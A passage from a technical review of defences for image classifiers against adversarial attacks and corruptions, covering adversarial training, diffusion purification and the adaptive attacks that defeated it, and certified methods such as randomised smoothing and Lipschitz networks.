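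Changing the data without training on attacks is less dependable. *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022) found that more training data improved accuracy in new domains, but filtering examples out reduced it. Filtering also significantly reduced resistance to attack on every benchmark tested.

Adversarial noise can also be added to a network's hidden layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) do this in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, using gradients that backpropagation already computes. They report better resistance to both attacks and corruptions, and found that noise in the early layers was enough. Their tests included PGD but predate AutoAttack, so the gains against attacks need checking with stronger attacks.

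### When to train jointly and how to set the mixture

Joint training is the better choice when an attack and a corruption can affect the same image, or when the system cannot tell which it is facing. Two specialised networks do not solve either problem. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a combination of two classifiers that each resist one kind of change may not resist either kind.

Separately trained networks can do better than a jointly trained one when the type of change is easy to recognise. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 tests, rotated pictures had black areas at the edges, so a system could send them to a rotation-trained network and all others to an L-infinity-trained one. Its average accuracy over the two attacks would be about 77%, compared with 73.0% for the best jointly trained network. A car could similarly use a fog sensor to choose between two networks, as long as an attacker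 cannot trigger the wrong choice.

For the sign recogniser, a sensible starting point is to corrupt or augment each image at random and then attack the result:

min over θ of E over (x, y) and c from C [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, c(x) + δ, y) ]

This approach averages the loss over weather and equipment faults, which nobody chooses to cause harm, and maximizes it over the attacker's changes. Training corrupts each image at random and then attacks it once, so it takes little more computation than ordinary adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues' CutMix method already follows this order, mixing images before attacking them.

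The engineers can then attack only a share λ of the augmented images and adjust λ as follows:

1. Start with λ at 1 and the required bound of 4/255.
2. Measure clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy and accuracy on each held-out family of corruption.
3. If the network meets the attack target with room to spare but misses a corruption target, lower λ and train again.
4. Among the networks that meet every target, choose the one with the highest clean accuracy.
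5. Add another method only if it improves the held-out results.

If no value of λ meets every target, the engineers can try a larger network or more varied data, and then add protection outside the classifier.

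## Cleaning the input before it is classified

Engineers can also leave the classifier as it is and clean each image before classification. Simple filters are fast, but they stop only attackers who do not expect them. Generative models stop more attacks, though far fewer than they appeared to in early tests, and can take seconds per image. They are also much better at removing noise than at removing fog or restoring contrast.

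### Simple transformations

Many attacks add fine patterns that people hardly notice, so one defence is to discard fine detail. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the finer ones. Suppose the rounding step is 40 and a pattern has a strength of 83, which rounds to 80. An attack that raises the strength to 93 has no effect, because 93 also rounds to 80. But an attack that raises it to 103 has twice the effect, because 103 rounds to 120 and a change of 20 becomes a change of 40.

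Reducing the bit depth rounds the pixel values. With three bits, each colour can take only eight values, about 36 brightness levels apart, so most small changes disappear.

Total-variation smoothing looks for an image z that stays close to the input x but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels:

min over z of ‖z − x‖² + λ · TV(z)

TV(z) is the sum of those differences, and λ sets their weight. Suppose an attack turns a row of four pixels at level 100 into 108, 92, 108 and 92. With λ at 20, leaving the row unchanged gives a penalty of 20 × 48 = 960, while returning every pixel to 100 gives a penalty of 4 × 8² = 256, so smoothing removes the attack. For a real edge, such as 100, 100, 200 and 200, the penalty is 2,000 for keeping it and 10,000 for flattening it, so the edge survives with slightly less contrast.

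Random resizing and padding, which Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed in 2017, enlarges the picture by a random amount and places it at a random position in a larger frame. This removes little from the picture, but it moves the attacker's pattern away from the pixels it was computed for.

These methods looked promising at first. Random resizing and padding came second in a 2017 defence competition. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested several of the other methods, along with image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. The best defence it tested stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the classifier but not the defence. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), smoothing and quilting worked best, especially when the classifier had trained on transformed images. But smoothing slowed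 classification, and quilting reduced accuracy on clean images.

Athalye and colleagues' 2018 work on masked gradients defeated all of these methods by ignoring the transformation when computing the gradient, averaging over its random choices, or both. Accuracy fell to zero for random resizing and for the strongest of the other transformations. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes another option for attackers, which is to train a network to imitate the transformation and use that network's gradients.

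JPEG compression still protects newer systems less well when the attacker has prepared for it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model that answers questions about text in photographs. Under pixel changes of up to 8/255, strong compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities between 60 and 95. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when they added attacks prepared for qualities down to 10, compared with 22.8% without a defence. In an earlier test that they cite, compression at quality 75 cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but an attack that took the compression into account succeeded 53.3% of the time.

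Nor did the filters that Ford and colleagues tested help with accidental noise.

### Denoising networks

A denoising network is trained on pairs of altered and clean images until its output for the altered image resembles the clean one. Small errors that remain can grow as they pass through the classifier, so Fangzhou Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser to make the classifier's internal values, rather than the pixels, match those of the clean image. Their denoiser won the 2017 competition, but in 2018 Athalye and Carlini reduced its accuracy to zero by attacking the denoiser and classifier as a single network.

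A later denoiser, DISCO, predicts the clean colour of each pixel from the surrounding area. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 47.2% under an attack that ignored the denoiser when computing gradients. Lee and Kim (*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2023) computed the gradients through the denoiser, and accuracy fell to zero.

A generative model learns what clean images look like, so it needs no examples of attacks. Early versions were weak, and one that predicts pixels one at a time left the classifier with only 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Diffusion models, which remove noise in many small steps, seemed much stronger.

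### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary images. For each input x, it works as follows:

1. Choose a step t*, where 0 means no added noise and 1 means almost pure noise.
2. Shrink the image slightly and add Gaussian noise ε in one operation: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. The value of α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
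3. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from t* back to 0. At each small step, the model estimates the noise, removes part of it and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the resulting image to the classifier.

The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to leave the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. They also proved an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, and this limit rises with t*. In their tests, the best t* was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

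The CIFAR-10 experiments used a t* of 0.1 against L-infinity attacks. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, while the attacker may change each value by at most eight. The noise hides the perturbation in any single pixel, but not in the image as a whole. A change of eight levels in all 3,072 values has a length of about 440, while the noise along the direction of that change has a standard deviation of only 41. Purification works only if the reverse process removes the attacker's pattern, so a well-informed attacker will look for a pattern that the process preserves.

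Some newer purifiers estimate the right amount of noise for each image. This did not help in Lin and colleagues' tests on shop pages, where smooth attacks hardly changed the estimate. At the same clean accuracy, a fixed amount of noise gave 75.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.7% for the estimated amount.

DiffPure's first results were better than those of adversarial training at the time. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 89.0% on clean images and 70.6% under AutoAttack. The best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data had 65.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. DiffPure also seemed to work against very different attacks. Under one that bends the image slightly, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on L-infinity attacks.

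When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the reverse process, clean accuracy rose slightly but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Much of the apparent protection could therefore have come from randomness that the attack had not averaged out.

### What stronger attacks left

DiffPure is hard to attack because an image passes through the diffusion model about a hundred times. Backpropagating through all these steps takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes the gradient on every run. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which solves a related equation instead of storing each step, but numerical errors can make its gradients unreliable.

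Lee and Kim computed gradients through a version of the reverse process with fewer, larger steps, then tested the resulting images on the real purifier. Their attack took 200 PGD steps and averaged each gradient over 20 draws of noise. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input image, and ADP is a similar, earlier purifier.

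| Purifier | Attack that ignores the purifier's gradient | Attack through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5 | 46.8 |
| ADP | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |

AutoAttack was also too weak here, leaving DiffPure with 63.6% robust accuracy. Another test, which used the exact gradient of the whole process, gave a result close to the lower figure. In *ADBM* (2024), DiffPure had 45.8% robust accuracy and 90.5% clean accuracy. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also cites evidence that the robustness gains originally reported were too high.

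Lee and Kim then tried to improve purification by repeating it eight times, with less noise in the early rounds, and combining ten such runs. This raised robust accuracy to 55.8%, still ten points below an adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet, their method scored 42.2% at 4/255, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training, but the attack used only 20 steps.

Adding a purifier to an adversarially trained network reduced its robust accuracy, in one case from 69.0% to 58.2%. Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from this combination, but they used the less reliable gradients. The sign recogniser's engineers therefore cannot assume that adding a second defence will improve robustness.

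Purification did better in Lin and colleagues' 2026 shop-page tests, in which an attacker changes one product photo by up to 64/255 to make an AI agent choose the wrong product. The table gives the agent's accuracy, in percent, on 60 attacked pages.

| Cleaning step | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
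| Added Gaussian noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion, usual noise | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The diffusion purifiers were clearly better than the simple cleaning steps, but the last column probably overstates their strength. The attack took 60 steps and averaged over two noise draws at each step, far fewer than in Lee and Kim's tests.

### The same idea for corruptions

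Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, used diffusion to clean images damaged by accident. Their method, diffusion-driven adaptation, adds noise and runs the reverse process as DiffPure does, but makes two changes. The first is guidance, which keeps the main structure of the picture in place. After each reverse step, the method adjusts the image zₜ₋₁:

zₜ₋₁ ← zₜ₋₁ − w · ∇‖φ(x) − φ(ẑ₀)‖

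Here x is the corrupted input, ẑ₀ is the current estimate of the clean image, and w is the strength of the adjustment. The function φ shrinks an image and enlarges it again, which removes fine detail, so the adjustment matches the two images only in their broad features. The other change is to classify both the original and the cleaned image and average the two sets of probabilities.

On the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, this raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7%, while DiffPure lowered it to 16.8%. A stronger network, ConvNeXt-B, improved from 45.6% to 49.4%, but only because of the averaging, since it scored 42.8% when it classified just the cleaned images.

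The best amount of guidance depends on the corruption. The next table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy on cleaned images alone, in percent. With a larger shrinking factor, the guidance preserves less detail from the input.

| Guidance | Shot noise | Elastic transformation | Frosted-glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 24.5 | 13.9 |
| Shrinking by 2 | 50.4 | 22.2 | 9.5 |
| Shrinking by 4 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 12.0 |
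| Shrinking by 8 | 40.4 | 41.6 | 19.7 |

Guidance more than doubled accuracy on images with shot noise, because shrinking an image averages away much of the noise while keeping the object's outline. Blur and elastic distortion also affect the broader structure, so detailed guidance reintroduces some of the damage. Gao and colleagues shrank images by a factor of 4 for all corruptions.

The method's gains were less reliable on ImageNet-C-bar, the set of less familiar corruptions. The ResNet-50 improved from 25.8% to 29.4%, but two newer networks each lost up to one point.

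### Why noise is easier to remove than fog

Diffusion models learn to remove independent noise from each pixel, so sensor noise closely resembles what they have trained on. Fog and low contrast change broad areas, and the added noise does not hide such changes. Suppose fog brightens a region of 32 by 32 pixels by ten levels. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 41 levels per pixel, its average over the region's 1,024 pixels has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 levels, so the brightening is still obvious, and enough noise to hide it would also hide the sign.

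The reverse process is unlikely to remove fog, because a foggy photograph is still a plausible photograph. Gao and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model may treat such pictures as natural because its training images include similar ones. Their guidance also keeps the output close to the broad features of the foggy input. Without the averaging step, accuracy dropped sharply on foggy and low-contrast images. Nie and colleagues likewise warn that DiffPure cannot handle colour corruptions.

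Attackers can exploit the same weakness with smooth, low-frequency changes. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 against DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes such changes, and both had 0.0% robust accuracy. The test covered only 64 images, and DiffBreak limits how different the picture looks instead of using the usual norm bound, so the result can't be compared directly with DiffPure's 46.8%. But it shows that changes can survive purification without making the picture look very different.

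### Weaknesses that purifiers share

Keeping the choice of purifier secret may not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added small random changes to images and recorded which pixels still varied after purification. These sensitive regions overlapped for every pair of purifiers they compared, although the methods ranged from simple blurring to diffusion.

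They then attacked a fast diffusion purifier that uses only three reverse steps and tried the same images on eight other purifiers. All the systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attack could change the images by at most 4/255. The table gives the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded.

| Purifier under test | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through the fast diffusion purifier |
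|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff, another diffusion purifier | 5.0 | 58.0 |

Across all eight purifiers, the second attack succeeded 79.5% of the time. Choosing a purifier at random for each image would therefore offer little protection. Attacks on weak purifiers worked much less often against strong ones. For example, images made to defeat the Gaussian filter fooled DiffPure only 7.8% of the time. The attacker knew the exact classifier in every test, so the results show the limits of hiding only the purifier, not the whole system.

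Adversarially trained networks also share weaknesses, but the risk is smaller so far. Among four such ImageNet classifiers, attacks made on one fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks succeeded between 14% and 42% of the time. The overlap was greater among three robust image encoders used with a language model. Attacks made on one encoder, FARE, succeeded against another, SimCLIP, 11.6% of the time, almost as often as direct attacks did (12.8%).

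### Delay and damage to clean images

Diffusion purification is too slow for many live systems. Nie and colleagues' method took 17.1 seconds per ImageNet picture with t* at 0.15, compared with 0.06 seconds for classification alone. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover almost 240 metres in 17.1 seconds. On different hardware, Gao and colleagues' method took 13.5 seconds. A faster version took 2.4 seconds, but accuracy on corrupted images fell from 29.7% to 27.0%.

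Using fewer reverse steps can save time with little loss of accuracy. *ADBM* tested a version of DiffPure that adds no fresh noise in the reverse process. Reducing the steps from 100 to ten lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2% and robust accuracy from 41.2% to 41.0%. Lin and colleagues reduced a purifier from 200 steps to four, which cut the time for a shop page from 45.6 to 1.05 seconds with almost no change in robustness.

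Small text is especially easy to damage. Many purifiers shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels, which lowered accuracy by 35.7 points on clean photographs containing text. Purifying overlapping tiles at the original resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points with a majority vote over 20 purified copies, and by 10.8 points with averaging over four copies. At 1.41 seconds per copy, purifying 20 copies one after another takes about 28 seconds.

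Purifiers can also add details that were not in the original image. Gao and colleagues' diffusion model did this to a clean photograph of a peacock. A few added strokes could change a digit on a road sign, so engineers should compare images of signs before and after cleaning, as well as measure average accuracy.

### Which cleaning steps serve both purposes

The two changes that make diffusion useful against corruption are likely to weaken it against attacks. Guidance keeps the output close to the input, which may include the attacker's pattern. When Lee and Kim tested GDMP, its strongest form of guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% but cut robust accuracy from 38.4% to 6.9%. Averaging also includes the network's prediction on the attacked original. If the network assigns 99% to a wrong label on the original and 90% to the correct one on the cleaned copy, the average can still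 favor the wrong label, by 54.5% to 45.5%.

Diffusion without guidance or averaging comes closest to defending against both attacks and accidental corruption, and only when the corruption resembles noise. It offers moderate resistance to norm-bounded attacks, but it removes noise less well than guided diffusion and does not correct fog or low contrast. JPEG compression, reduced bit depth, smoothing and random resizing should not count towards the target for resisting attacks.

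For a sign recogniser in a moving car, adversarial training and augmentation are better choices because they add no delay when the network is running. A denoiser matched to the camera may still help in low light, if the engineers train the classifier on the denoiser's output and test the two together against attacks. Slow diffusion is more practical for stored photographs, such as those a mapping company uses to record speed limits. The company could use guidance and averaging on photographs from its own cameras, and turn both off for pictures that strangers submit.

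## Proving that small changes cannot alter the answer

Better attacks showed that diffusion purifiers were weaker than they had seemed, and the same could happen to any defence tested only by attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated distance can alter the network's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomised smoothing, the main method for large networks, derives this proof from the network's accuracy on inputs with random noise added. The proven distances are small, though, and they shrink most on images with fog, frost or snow.

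### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate gives a certified radius for one input, and every altered version of that input within the radius gets the same answer. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that the certified answer is stable but not necessarily correct. If the sign recogniser reads a 30 sign as "80" with a certified radius of 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 will make it read "30".

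Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with at least a given certified radius. The network's accuracy under the best possible attack is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under AutoAttack.

Most certificates use the L2 norm. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or eight levels in each of 1,000 pixels. A sticker on a road sign usually changes the image far more than that.

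### Randomised smoothing as a procedure

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a second one, g, from it. The answer of g is the class that f chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. To classify and certify an image x:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and note the most common class, A.
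2. Make a fresh and much larger set of noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how many f labels A.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit p on the true probability of A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is one half or less, decline to answer. Otherwise, return A with the certified radius below.

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The second set has to be fresh because A was chosen for winning the vote in the first set, so its share there is likely to be too high. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(p), is 0.64. This formula assumes that all the remaining votes could go to one rival class. If the runner-up's probability is known to be at most q, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is 0.73 for the same σ and p when q is 0.05.

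The number of copies matters because p is a cautious estimate. If 90 of 100 copies get the label A, p is only about 0.78 and the radius is 0.38. With 90,000 of 100,000, the radius is 0.63. Even if f labels every one of n copies A, p cannot exceed 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius:

| Noisy copies | Highest possible p | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
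| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

### Why the proof works

When an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much.

To find the largest possible change in the vote, Cohen and colleagues consider every classifier that gives A a probability of at least p around x, and ask which of them would lose the most votes after the move. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about telling two distributions apart, shows that the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only the noise along δ matters for that classifier, so after the move A's share of the vote is

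Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

For the flat-boundary classifier with p at 0.9 and σ at 0.5, moving the input by 0.3 cuts A's share of the votes to 75%, and moving it by 0.64 cuts the share to 50%. A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. Any other classifier with the same p gives A at least as many votes after the same move. p and σ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond this one.

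The radius is the expression Ford and colleagues used to relate errors in noise to the distance of the nearest error, with the error rate μ equal to 1 − p. Their result was an estimate that relied on the network's boundary being nearly flat, but with smoothing the radius is a guaranteed minimum for any network, so high accuracy in random noise proves resistance to attack.

The guarantee covers the voting system g but not the plain network f. The network may have a small pocket of errors 0.01 away from the image, where an attack would find it but random noise would almost never land. Those errors hardly affect the vote. The network can even misread the clean image while labeling most of the noisy copies correctly. A developer who certifies g and then installs f therefore has no guarantee.

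### Denoised smoothing

The network f must classify very noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with added Gaussian noise. Denoised smoothing instead removes the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this with a publicly available diffusion model and no further training.

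For each noisy copy, they look for the step of the diffusion process whose noise has the right strength. At a step with parameter α, the noise is as strong relative to the image as in smoothing when

σ² = (1 − α)/α

Noise with a σ of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale has a σ of 1 on the −1-to-1 scale that the diffusion model uses, so α is 0.5. After the noisy copy is multiplied by √α, the diffusion model estimates the clean image in a single pass, and a classifier labels the result. One pass is faster than the usual many small steps. It also gave higher accuracy, probably because each extra step adds new noise and destroys some information about the original.

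The proof holds for any base classifier f, including one that denoises the input before classifying it. Even an attacker who knows the diffusion model therefore cannot change the answer with a perturbation inside the certified radius. DiffPure, by contrast, classifies only one purified copy of the input and has no certificate.

The table compares the two methods on ImageNet. Each row uses the best of three values of σ for that radius, and all accuracies are percentages.

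| L2 radius | Noise-trained network: clean | Certified | Diffusion denoiser: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 82.8 | 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 77.1 | 54.3 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 60.0 | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 60.0 | 13.1 |

Part of the improvement comes from a larger classifier with more training data. The advantage disappears at large radii, where strong noise hides too much of the picture. At a radius of 3, the best network trained specially for smoothing scored 23.4%.

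More recent work has improved on these results. The denoiser's mistakes produce images unlike those the classifier trained on, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the most harmful mistakes. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from the best earlier method's 89.8% to 92.0%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) improved on Carlini and colleagues by two points at a radius of zero on 250 ImageNet pictures, but by less at larger radii.

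A single σ also works poorly across varied images. Weak noise cannot certify large radii, and strong noise fails on some images that weak noise would certify at small radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The proof still holds if σ is constant near the image, so the method also certifies the choice of σ and reports the smaller of the two radii. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that varied the noise. Classification took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

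### Interval bounds

Deterministic certificates involve no sampling and no chance of error from an unlucky draw. The simplest kind, interval bound propagation, follows a range of possible values through the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights W and offsets b, where each range has a centre μ and a half-width r:

μ′ = Wμ + b  r′ = |W| · r

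Suppose two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.3, each can change by up to 0.1, and a unit weights them by 2 and −1. The unit's output is 0.7 for the original pixels and can change by at most 0.3, so it stays between 0.4 and 1.0. After the last layer, the answer is certified if the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score.

Interval arithmetic often gives wider ranges than necessary because it ignores how the values of different units are related. If two units copy the same pixel, and that pixel can change by 0.1 in either direction, the difference between the units is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives it a range of -0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Exact verifiers avoid them by splitting the problem into cases, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

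Networks trained only on attacks are especially hard to certify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested one that scored 41.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A verifier given up to ten minutes per image could not certify any of the first 500 test images. The network's resistance was too hard to prove, but that does not mean the network was easy to attack.

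Certified training therefore includes the bounds in the loss. For each wrong label, let a be the correct label's lead in score under an actual attack, and let b be its guaranteed minimum lead from the interval bounds. One common method computes the loss from

(1 − α)·a + α·b

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 trains on the bounds alone. De Palma also trains the network to produce internal features like those of an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%.

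### Networks with limited sensitivity

Another deterministic approach limits how strongly a network can react to any change. A network is L-Lipschitz if its scores never move more than L times as far as its input, with both distances in the L2 norm. When the scores move by a distance d, the gap between the top two can shrink by at most √2·d. The certified radius is therefore

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

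With L at 1 and a gap of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. The calculation takes a single pass through the network.

L is hard to keep small. Multiplying the limits of the layers gives a valid L, but ten layers that can each double a distance give an L of 1,024, which reduces the radius in the example to 0.0003. A wide gap in the scores does not prove that the answer is stable unless L is known. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image disappears within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

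Most designs keep L at 1 by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing distances. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update these matrices so that they stay orthogonal throughout training. They also proved that a convolution within one channel preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1, which shifts the image. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring parts of a picture by shifting some channels by one position. This made it possible to train networks with up to two billion parameters. However, the attention layers of standard transformers are not Lipschitz.

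Smoothing also limits sensitivity. For each class, Φ⁻¹ of its share of the vote is 1/σ-Lipschitz, however erratic the original network is. This limit comes from averaging over noise, which is why smoothing needs so many passes through the network.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best certificates for L2 changes. These are recent deterministic results, in percent:

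| Data | Certified bound | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | Lipschitz | 92.7 | 81.7 | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | Lipschitz | 92.7 | 55.8 | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | Lipschitz | 57.0 | 41.2 | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | Lipschitz | 41.0 | 22.4 | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | Interval bounds | 81.59 | 64.43 | De Palma |
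| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | Interval bounds | 55.18 | 35.05 | De Palma |

Denoised smoothing still does far better than the Lipschitz network on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, with a certified accuracy of 54.3%. Carlini and colleagues measured this on 1,000 test images, and each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider even that risk too high for security-critical uses.

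At 8/255, adversarial training reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than twice De Palma's certified accuracy. Most of the gap comes from training a network to be provable, which lowers its accuracy both on clean images and under attack. Weak proofs explain little of it, since De Palma's network scored 36.40% under AutoAttack, only slightly above its certified accuracy.

An L2 certificate gives little protection against L-infinity attacks on large pictures. An L2 change of 1.0, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, alters each value by only two-thirds of a brightness level. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) tested its Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity attacks. The network had a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an L2 radius of 36/255. Its accuracy was 68.8% under L-infinity attacks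 of up to 2/255 but 21.0% under attacks of up to 8/255.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe a seriously flawed published certifier that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. One common mistake is to estimate L with a method that approaches the true value from below. Stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

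### Certificates for rotation, brightness and blur

Natural changes are often too large for a norm bound but simple to describe. For example, brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.3 is a change with an L2 norm of 16.6, but a single number describes it. Smoothing can use random brightness shifts instead of noise in each pixel. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the classifier is right on at least 99% of them, the same formula certifies every shift of up to 0.2 × 2.33, or 0.47.

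This works because two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift. Researchers call transformations that combine this way resolvable. Gaussian blur is also resolvable, since blurring an image twice is the same as applying one stronger blur. Brightness shifts stop being resolvable when pixel values reach the end of the scale, because clipping destroys information.

Rotation is harder because the software has to interpolate between pixels, so rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives slightly different values from rotating it by 30. DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, calculates the range of values each pixel can take over an interval of angles, then passes these ranges through the network. In 2021, Linyi Li and colleagues introduced TSS, which smooths over the parameters of a transformation. For rotation, it tests many closely spaced angles and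 proves a limit on how much the picture can change between them. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way was 30.4%.

*General Lipschitz* (2023) extends smoothing to combinations of resolvable transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) handles more complicated transformations, such as zoom blur, by using a second network to approximate them. GSmooth's accuracy under adaptive attacks was always above its certified accuracy, as it should be if the certificates are valid.

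A certificate can also guarantee average accuracy over a set of images instead of each answer. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) does this for changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. The guarantee holds up to a limit on the average size of the change, measured by a Wasserstein distance. Such a limit suits accidental changes better than a worst-case bound on every image.

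These methods do not handle fog and snow well. A certificate could cover the density of one fog cloud, but the next photograph has a different cloud, and describing every possible cloud takes many parameters. Snow completely hides parts of the picture, and how much real fog obscures an object depends on its distance. A proof would apply only to the fog in the mathematical model, which may differ from real fog.

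L2 certificates cannot practically be extended to cover severe fog, which changes a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 10. Certifying that radius with a vote share of 99% would require noise with a σ of 4.3, more than four times the full range from black to white.

### Certified networks on corrupted images

A smoothed network can still certify its answer on a foggy photograph, and the certificate covers small attacks on that photograph. But corruption usually makes the certified radius smaller and the answer more likely to be wrong.

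Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, using the average certified radius and counting wrong answers as zero. They compared ordinary noise training with their own augmentation, FourierMix, which randomly alters the strength and position of an image's wave patterns at all frequencies, then blends the results as AugMix does. Training with FourierMix also rewards consistent predictions across the altered and noisy copies. They used a σ of 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet.

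| Test images | CIFAR-10: noise training | CIFAR-10: FourierMix | ImageNet: noise training | ImageNet: FourierMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
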